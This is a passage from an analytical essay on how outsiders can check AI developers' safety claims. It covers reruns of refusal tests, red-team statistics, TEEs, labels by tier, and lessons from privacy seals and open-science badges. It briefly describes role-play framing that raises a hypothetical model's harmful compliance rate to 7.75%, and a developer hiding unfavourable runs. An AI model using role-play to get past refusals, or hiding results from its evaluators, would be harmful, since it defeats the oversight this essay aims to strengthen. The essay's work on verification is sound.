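Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reports that benchmarks made up around 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's in the model cards it examined. Outsiders could in principle rerun all of these benchmarks. But Epoch AI also finds that models soon reach the top of public benchmarks, with uncertain implications for real danger. A developer could therefore have most of its results reproduced without anyone checking the evidence that matters most.

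An outside team can replay a successful red-team attack to see whether it still works, but it can't replay a failure to find one. If a team finds an average of one serious flaw in 100 hours of work, by chance alone it will find none about 37% of the time (e⁻¹). With two equally skilled teams, one would find a flaw and the other would find none in almost half of all cases. A second exercise is still worth doing as an independent evaluation, and the card should report the hours and findings of both teams.

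The human studies measure "uplift", or how much better people do on a dangerous task with a model's help than with ordinary tools such as internet search. STREAM's first version doesn't cover them. Suppose 30% of participants succeed with the model and 15% without it, with 20 people in each group. The 15-point difference would have a margin of error of about 25 points either way, and a repeat of the study would find no benefit, or even worse results with the model, about one time in six. Researchers would need about 120 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size.

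An outside team can more easily regrade the participants' work. Anthropic could, for instance, give outside graders the reports that its teams wrote with help from Mythos 5.2. The graders could check the scores, but not whether the participants tried hard or resembled real attackers.

A judgement that overall risk is low combines many results with assumptions about attackers, safeguards and the future. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that others can cleanly verify or falsify. She adds that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to seize control. The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that companies' frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds and clear authority over decisions.

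METR reviews such judgements, but if it reaches the same verdict as the company from the same evidence, it hasn't reproduced a measurement. The company can make its verdict easier to check by listing the results it depends on, labelling each one separately, and stating what evidence would have changed the verdict.

### What lapses after an update

A result remains true of the version the company tested, but may no longer apply to the product after a change. If the company retrains or compresses the model, every result needs rechecking. If it changes only a filter or the system prompt, tests of the bare model still hold, but the 2% figure no longer does. A new judge model does not affect the old result, but makes the next one hard to compare with it. A better attack would not change the count of 8, but it could invalidate the conclusion that the model is safe enough.

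Anchored results are the strictest about updates, because any change to the weights or filters changes a hash. The other two tiers need a rule for deciding when a change matters. Charnock and colleagues suggest that outside testing with black-box access might be enough for a minor update, with deeper access for a large jump in ability. That seems sensible, but the developer would usually decide which updates count as minor.

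Small changes can also add up. Suppose each of ten updates raises the compliance rate by 0.4 percentage points. Each adds only one or two compliances in 400, which nobody could distinguish from chance, but together they raise the rate from 2% to 6%, which is over the limit. The company should compare each new version with the last fully tested one, not just with the one before it. It should also repeat the full test after a set period, even if every update looked harmless.

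Under the European Code, developers must submit a model report before release and update it as risks change, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Crash-test ratings for cars offer a simple model for labels. Euro NCAP has published them since 1997, has changed its tests repeatedly, and marks ratings from different periods as not comparable.

### Small and open-weight developers

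Identity and reproduction are easier for developers that publish their weights. Anyone can hash the files, run the 400 requests and publish the count, without a contract or the developer's permission. The developer doesn't need to keep an old version running, as long as copies remain online.

Developers of open-weight models have a harder time showing that a result still applies. Users can remove the filters or train the model further, and Chae and colleagues warn that a model's safety properties don't automatically carry over to versions derived from it. Under their proposed checklist, whoever modifies a model would test it again after preference tuning or distillation (training one model on another's output) and compare it with the original. If a hundred people publish modified versions, the original developer's 2% result isn't evidence about any of them until somebody reruns the test.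 This is reasonable to ask because the 400 requests cost so little to run, provided they are safe to share.

Because a developer can't recall published weights, outside testing after release is a poor substitute for testing before it. Publishing the weights also changes the most relevant test, which should let an outside team turn off the filters and train the model further, since an attacker could do both.

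For a small company, the fixed costs matter most. A start-up could fill in a STREAM-style table in a few days and sign its records almost for free, but an outside audit could take a large share of its revenue. The European Code lets smaller companies give certain oversight duties to an individual instead of a committee. A small developer with harmless test items could save more by publishing the items and code, so that customers and researchers can rerun the tests themselves.

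## Should published claims be labelled by tier?

If the invented company had to print a label next to its 2%, a customer could see at a glance whether anyone outside the company had checked the number. The argument for putting such labels on every safety claim has five premises:

1. Readers can't now tell what stands behind a claim.
2. Some kinds of backing are more reliable than others.
3. Readers would understand the labels.
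4. Labels would lead developers to back their claims better.
5. The benefits would exceed the cost.

The first premise is nearly settled, while hardly anyone has tested the third.

### What readers can see now

Outsiders can't confirm that a company tested the same system they are using, or that its transcript of the test is complete, as Audrey Tang (2026) points out in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*. The *Evaluation Cards* survey supports this point, since nearly all the results it collected lacked a setting needed to rerun the test.

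Most people who come across a safety figure see it in a news story or a sales pitch and never open the card. A two-word label could still reach them, because it is easier to quote with the figure than a paragraph of caveats. A patient reader can already find out a good deal without labels. METR, for example, disclosed how far it had relied on Anthropic's own scores for version 5.1, so a label would have added nothing for anyone who read that passage.

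But labels can't make up for missing detail. If the company marks its 2% figure as "self-reported" and keeps the 400 requests private, readers know whom they are trusting but can't check the number.

### Whether the tiers form a ladder

The weak form of the second premise is easy to defend. In Gujarat, auditors whom the plants had chosen and paid failed to report most of the violations. But labelling by tier assumes a stronger form, that each tier provides everything the tier below it does and more. Three versions of the company's test show the difficulty with this assumption.

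In the first case, the test is badly chosen, with 400 requests so crude that almost any recent model would refuse them. The company hashes the log, signs it and enters it in a public transparency log, and the count of 8 is correct. But a skilled attacker gets through one time in five, so readers can learn almost nothing about the danger from the record, even though it is genuine.

In the second, a university laboratory repeats the company's test. It obtains the 400 requests, writes its own script from the published marking rule and counts 9 compliances. It posts the result with no hash or signature. Because it wrote its own script, it would probably have noticed if the company had been counting timed-out requests as refusals.

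In the third, the company sets up a TEE on its own. It writes the code, chooses the requests, runs the test with three different system prompts and publishes the lowest score. The TEE's report shows that a particular program and model produced 8 in 400. But nobody outside the company has read the program or knows about the other two runs.

If cryptographic evidence earns the top label, the first and third results both outrank the laboratory's. A stricter rule that requires a TEE would exclude the first, but the company could satisfy it by running the same crude requests in a TEE. The laboratory's document is probably the best evidence for a reader who wants to know whether the count is right. A reader who suspects that the company swapped the model might prefer the TEE, because the laboratory had to take the company's word for which version it was testing.

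The tiers are therefore only partly ordered. One kind of backing clearly beats another if it does at least as well on all five properties and better on one. A laboratory that signs its report has improved it, but a company that replaces the laboratory with a signature has made a trade. The table compares the main mechanisms:

| Mechanism | Identity | Integrity | Execution | Completeness | Validity |
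|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed report by the developer | Developer's word | Developer's word | Developer's word | Developer's word | Readers can judge the test |
| Plan registered in advance | Names a model, or a rule for choosing one | No | No | For registered tests | Fixes the limit beforehand |
| Hashes, signature and public log | Names a model | After signing | No | No | No |
| Spot checks of committed records | Names a model | After commitment | In part | No | No |
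| Test in a TEE | Yes | From answer to total | Yes, if hardware and code are sound | No | No |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Yes | From answer to total | For the steps it covers | No | No |
| Outside rerun, same requests | If the team can confirm the version | Indirectly | Mostly | No | No |
| Outside rerun, new requests | If the team can confirm the version | Indirectly | Mostly | No | In part |
| Independent evaluation | For its own result | No | No | No | In part |
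| Audit with access to all logs | From records | With the original logs | If the logs are detailed | If no logs are missing | The reasoning |

In the completeness column, only a registered plan and an audit with full access offer much outside evidence, and neither is one of the three tiers. So the company could move from the bottom label to the top one without revealing its 7.75% result from the role-play version.

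How much labelling by tier would help depends on how safety claims usually go wrong, and nobody has counted. In the older antidepressant trials, most of the unfavourable results never appeared in a journal. If AI developers behave similarly, the most common failure is leaving unfavourable results unpublished, which a three-tier scale does not cover.

### One rank or several fields

A label could instead have separate fields. *Three questions to ask before you trust an AI safety claim* argues that assurance in every field comes down to who checked, what the check can prove and what it covers. A label for system cards could state the evaluator, the evidence of completeness and the cryptographic evidence. The three results above would then look like this:

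| Result | Single rank | Evaluator | Completeness | Cryptographic evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed record of a crude test | Anchored, under a loose rule | Developer | No registered plan | Log signed after the run |
| Careful outside rerun | Reproduced | University laboratory, same requests | No registered plan | None |
| TEE run by the developer alone | Anchored | Developer | No registered plan | Model, code and total |

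The fields clearly show that the two "anchored" results had no outside evaluator. They also cover work that the tiers can't classify, such as METR's evaluation of Mythos 5.2, for which the first field could read "METR, own tasks". A laboratory that both reran a test and signed its result would get credit for both, whereas a single rank could reflect only one.

A single rank is easier to remember and sort by than three separate fields. Three fields for each of 50 results make 150 entries, and many readers would skip them all. Companies would also advertise their best field and leave out the others, so "cryptographically verified" would appear in the press release and "no registered plan" only in the card. Developers could reduce the number of entries by labelling only the claims they use to justify a release. To limit selective advertising, the rules for the label could require all three fields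 to appear together, with fixed wording and no blanks.

None of the fields grades validity. A validity grade would be an expert's opinion, and experts often disagree about whether a test resembles a real attack. A plain statement of scope, such as "400 written requests in English, one attempt each", would help readers more than a grade.

### Labels already in use

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, runs a public registry called STAR in which cloud companies report on their security. At level 1, a company answers a standard questionnaire about itself. At level 2, an outside auditor assesses the company. Both levels use the same catalogue of security controls, so level 2 covers everything level 1 does and adds the auditor's check.

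Self-reported and reproduced results could form a similar ladder, since a reproduction repeats the developer's own test. But the third tier, a cryptographic anchor, doesn't add any outside checking, because the developer can produce one alone.

Two formats for AI results come closer to having separate fields. In Hugging Face's format for model cards, an entry can have a "verified" mark, which means Hugging Face generated the result instead of copying it from the model's author. A signed token lets software confirm the result's source. Every Eval Ever, a shared format for evaluation records, has a field that shows whether the evaluator was the model's developer (first party) or somebody else (third party).

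These fields are easy to fill in, and software can filter results by them. But "third party" covers both a laboratory that spent a month running its own tests and one that summarised the developer's scores. Neither the mark nor the field shows whether the developer left out an unfavourable run.

### What happened to web privacy seals

An earlier attempt to label trustworthiness went badly. From the late 1990s, websites displayed seals from organisations such as TRUSTe to reassure visitors about privacy. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) compared sites with and without a seal, using SiteAdvisor data on about half a million popular sites. SiteAdvisor's software gave each site a fresh email address, installed any programs on offer and recorded the spam and spyware that followed. By this measure, 50 of the 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal (5.4%) were untrustworthy,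 compared with 2.5% of sites without one.

Edelman's explanation is adverse selection. If a seal is easy to get, the sites that most need to look honest have the strongest reason to apply. He shows that a seal should raise a rational visitor's confidence only if

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy),

meaning that trustworthy sites are more likely to have it. In his data, 0.17% of trustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, against 0.38% of untrustworthy ones. A well-informed visitor would have trusted a site slightly less after seeing it.

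The same condition applies to labels on safety claims. Suppose 80% of published claims about refusal rates are sound. If 60% of the sound claims and 20% of the unsound ones carry a label, a labelled claim has a 92% chance of being sound. But if the label is so easy to get that developers with weak results seek it most, and 30% of the sound claims and 60% of the unsound ones carry it, the chance falls to 67%, below the 80% that readers would assume if they ignored the label.

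TRUSTe (2006) disputed an early version of the study, saying that 12% of applicants failed and that every certified site had to change something before it received the seal. Both statements could be true without contradicting Edelman, because an unusually bad group of applicants can still be bad after 12% are rejected. TRUSTe collected fees from the sites, relied mainly on their descriptions of themselves, and had reportedly revoked only two certifications in ten years. The FTC (2015) approved a final order against the company after alleging that it skipped more than 1,000 of the yearly rechecks it had promised between 2006 and 2013.

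Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which is a reason for some caution. SiteAdvisor also tested things that TRUSTe's rules didn't cover. A site could send its users hundreds of emails a week or bundle adware with its downloads and still qualify for the seal. So part of the gap may exist because the rules were narrow, not because sites broke them. That is not very reassuring for AI labels, since Edelman thinks visitors took the seal as a sign of good behaviour in general. Readers could easily make the same mistake with "cryptographically anchored", and it is uncertain whether they can tell accountants' levels of assurance apart.

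Edelman suggests that visitors kept trusting the seal because some learn slowly and others never learn, so a certifier can rely for years on the reputation of its first members. None of the 28 sites that TRUSTe had certified by January 1998 was untrustworthy, though Edelman had to judge these early members by their later behaviour. By January 2006, 3.4% of its 1,554 certified sites were untrustworthy. The first AI developers to adopt a label would probably be careful ones too, so good results in its first year would be weak evidence of how reliable it would be in its fifth.

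BBBOnLine, a stricter rival, examined its applicants in detail, and only 3 of the 287 sites with its privacy seal in Edelman's data (1.0%) were untrustworthy. This isn't firm evidence that its sites were safer, because at the rate for uncertified sites, a group of 287 would contain three or fewer untrustworthy sites about 7% of the time. Websites could choose their certifier, and most chose the less demanding one. BBBOnLine had a backlog of applications and later closed the programme to new applicants, apparently because so few sites had joined.

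Edelman suggests making certifiers liable for negligent approvals and publishing the complaints they receive. For AI labels, it would also help to base each field on a fact that outsiders can check, such as whether a registered plan exists, and as little as possible on the issuer's general approval.

### What open-science badges changed

Scientific journals have tried something closer to the fourth premise. In January 2014, the journal Psychological Science began printing a badge on articles with publicly available data. *Badges to Acknowledge Open Practices* (Kidwell, Lazarević et al., 2016) compared 2,478 articles from that journal and four others that offered no badges. The share of Psychological Science articles reporting open data rose from 2.5% before the change to 22.8% afterwards, reaching 39.4% in the first half of 2015. In the other four journals, it stayed between about 2% and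 3%.

The badge was also a sign of better data. Among the journal's articles that pointed to data on a website, 38 of the 46 with a badge had complete data, compared with 7 of the 18 without one.

One journal's success can't show that the badge caused it. Psychological Science introduced other reforms at around the same time, and these may have attracted authors who already shared their data. At another journal, *Badges for sharing data and code at Biostatistics* found an increase of only 7.6 percentage points in data sharing and no effect on code sharing.

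The only randomised trial of badges found no effect on data sharing. Rowhani-Farid, Aldcroft and Barnett (2020), in *Did awarding badges increase data sharing in BMJ Open?*, offered a badge to one group of medical researchers and not to another. Researchers shared their data for two of 57 papers in the first group and two of 54 in the second. The odds ratio was 0.9, with a 95% interval from 0.1 to 9.0, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit or a modest harm. It probably would have detected an increase as large as the one at *Psychological Science*. Medical researchers often have to consider patients' privacy, which may have made them less responsive to a badge.

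Later studies tested whether the badge meant what readers would assume. The journal's guidelines offered the badge to authors who published the data "necessary to reproduce the reported result". In *Analytic reproducibility in articles receiving open data badges*, Hardwicke, Bohn and colleagues (2021) repeated some fairly simple calculations from 25 badged articles whose data had already passed a usability check. They reproduced all the numbers they checked in 9 articles without help, and in 6 more after the original authors explained what they had done. The other 10 articles each still had at least one discrepancy of 10% or more, or lacked the information needed to finish the calculations. None of the discrepancies seemed to affect an article's conclusions.

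Crüwell, Apthorp and Baker (2023), in *What's in a badge?*, examined the first issue in which every research article had the badge. Teams of at least three researchers tried to reproduce the results of each of the 14 articles. They rated one article as exactly reproducible and three as essentially so. The journal had relied on a form that authors filled in about their own articles. Its editor apologised because the form had not asked for the analysis code, although the guidelines did.

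Badges may well have led authors to post data, which the form covered, but they did much less to ensure that others could reproduce the results. If AI developers respond in the same way, a label for signed records will lead many of them to sign their records but do much less to make their results reproducible. A label that requires a registered plan and a result for every planned test would be harder to earn and more useful.

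Psychological Science has since moved from disclosure to checking. It now requires quantitative articles to be reproducible from their data, and its *Call for Volunteers* asks for people to help verify this before publication. Labels also need rechecking later. At Biostatistics, 64% of the articles that provided data or code had broken links. A label for tests that outsiders can rerun should carry a date and lapse when the model or the requests are no longer available.

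### Whether the labels would be worth the cost

Printing a label costs almost nothing; most of the expense is the work behind it. Hardwicke and colleagues spent a median of seven hours per article checking only two or three paragraphs of results. At seven hours per claim, checking the calculations behind 50 claims in a system card would take 350 hours, or about nine weeks for one person. Rerunning the tests or serving a model from TEEs would cost more.

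For a leading developer, even a small reduction in risk would justify labelling claims by tier. Suppose the labels and the checks behind them cost $100,000 per release. They would pay for themselves if they reduced the chance of a $1 billion disaster by 1 in 10,000. But nobody can measure a change that small, and the labels might increase the risk instead, for example by reassuring a customer who would otherwise have asked for the test log.

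Labels could also discourage disclosure. System cards contain many results that no law requires, and a company that had to print "self-reported" or "no registered plan" beside each one might leave those results out. Small developers would feel more pressure to do so, because they can rarely afford an outside check. Companies would be less likely to omit results if "self-reported" were a neutral description that appeared on most results from every developer, and if large customers asked why a test had disappeared since the last card.

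Filling in the evaluator field takes almost no work, since the developer already knows who ran each test. Stating whether a plan exists is just as easy, though writing and following one takes more work. Requiring cryptographic evidence for every claim is much harder to justify, because it takes more work and, for most claims in a card, a false record is probably a smaller worry than a poor test or an omitted run. A developer could reserve such evidence for the few results on which a release decision depends.

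### Rival schemes

Vishwarupe and colleagues also propose three tiers, but theirs classify a claim by who can see the evidence:

| Tier | Who can see the evidence | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | A full empirical conclusion |
| Controlled | A confidential panel or approved auditors | A strong but qualified conclusion |
| Restricted | Nobody outside | Background only |

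An accepted paper would be labelled "Publicly Reproducible", "Confidentially Reviewed" or "Restricted Claim". The first label means that somebody could rerun the test, even if nobody has. If the invented company published its 400 requests, marking rule and code, and gave outsiders access to the version it tested, its 2% figure would be in the top tier of this scheme but in the bottom tier of the scheme based on reproduction and cryptography.

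The scheme's best feature is that it limits what the developer may conclude from weak evidence. If the company refused to show its requests to anyone, it could mention the 2% as background but couldn't claim that the model was below the 5% limit. With an ordinary label, the company could still make that claim, with a tag beside it.

Authors would also submit an inventory of their safety claims, stating for each one which version of the system they tested, in what setting and with which components, and what remained uncertain. In a made-up example, one paper makes three claims. A test on 2,400 weapons-related prompts goes to the confidential panel, a result on a public benchmark is open to everyone, and 90 days of monitoring data count only as context. A single label on the whole paper would hide these differences, as would a single label on a system card.

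Developers could game the tiers by calling harmless test items dangerous. Vishwarupe and colleagues would let reviewers challenge that classification and, in bad cases, reject the paper. That works at a conference, but nobody can reject a system card, so a regulator or a large customer would have to enforce the rule. The confidential panel would also have limited capacity, beginning with at most five papers per conference.

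Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want developers to publish a standard, machine-readable file about each AI system, which they compare to a nutrition label. They say a signature can guarantee the file's integrity but not its truthfulness, and they warn that without outside checks the files could become "compliance theater". Auditors would therefore rerun evaluations on the same hashed datasets, and an authority could revoke a certificate if the system behaved differently in use.

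Their sample file describes a system that helps recruiters sort job applications. It has separate entries for an internal audit, a third-party report and a signature, so it already separates the type of evaluator from the cryptography. But the entry for the third-party report contains only its type and a hash. A reader can't tell who wrote the report, what it tested or whether it was favourable, and the only signature on the file is the developer's. The third party should sign its own entry and state there what it did.

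Wasi and colleagues expect government buyers to spread the format by requiring it in contracts, perhaps within one to two years. They point to the software bill of materials, which spread after a 2021 US executive order. But the same order also led to the security form for federal suppliers, which the government no longer requires, so the precedent is less encouraging than they suggest.

Tang's proposal concerns safety cases. UK AISI describes a safety case as a precise claim about what "safe" means, the evidence, and an argument that links the two. Tang wants outsiders to be able to check the evidence in three steps:

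1. Each released version of a model carries a hash as part of its name, so users can tell whether today's model is the same as yesterday's.
2. The developer runs the system card's tests in a TEE, which records the complete transcripts and hashes of the inputs.
3. The developer puts an identical copy of the system in escrow and commits in advance to when it will release it, for example once public models are at least as capable in every risky area.

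The first two steps resemble the anchored tier and have the same gaps in completeness and validity. The argument that links the evidence to the claim still needs a human critic.

Unlike a label, escrow would eventually let anyone test the invented company's system. Once the system became public, people could put the 400 requests to it inside a role-play story and find a rate near 7.75%, or try attacks that the company never thought of. A company that expected this would have more reason to report the role-play result from the start. But the check might come years after the release, too late for anyone who had relied on the 2%, and somebody would have to protect the weights from theft until then.
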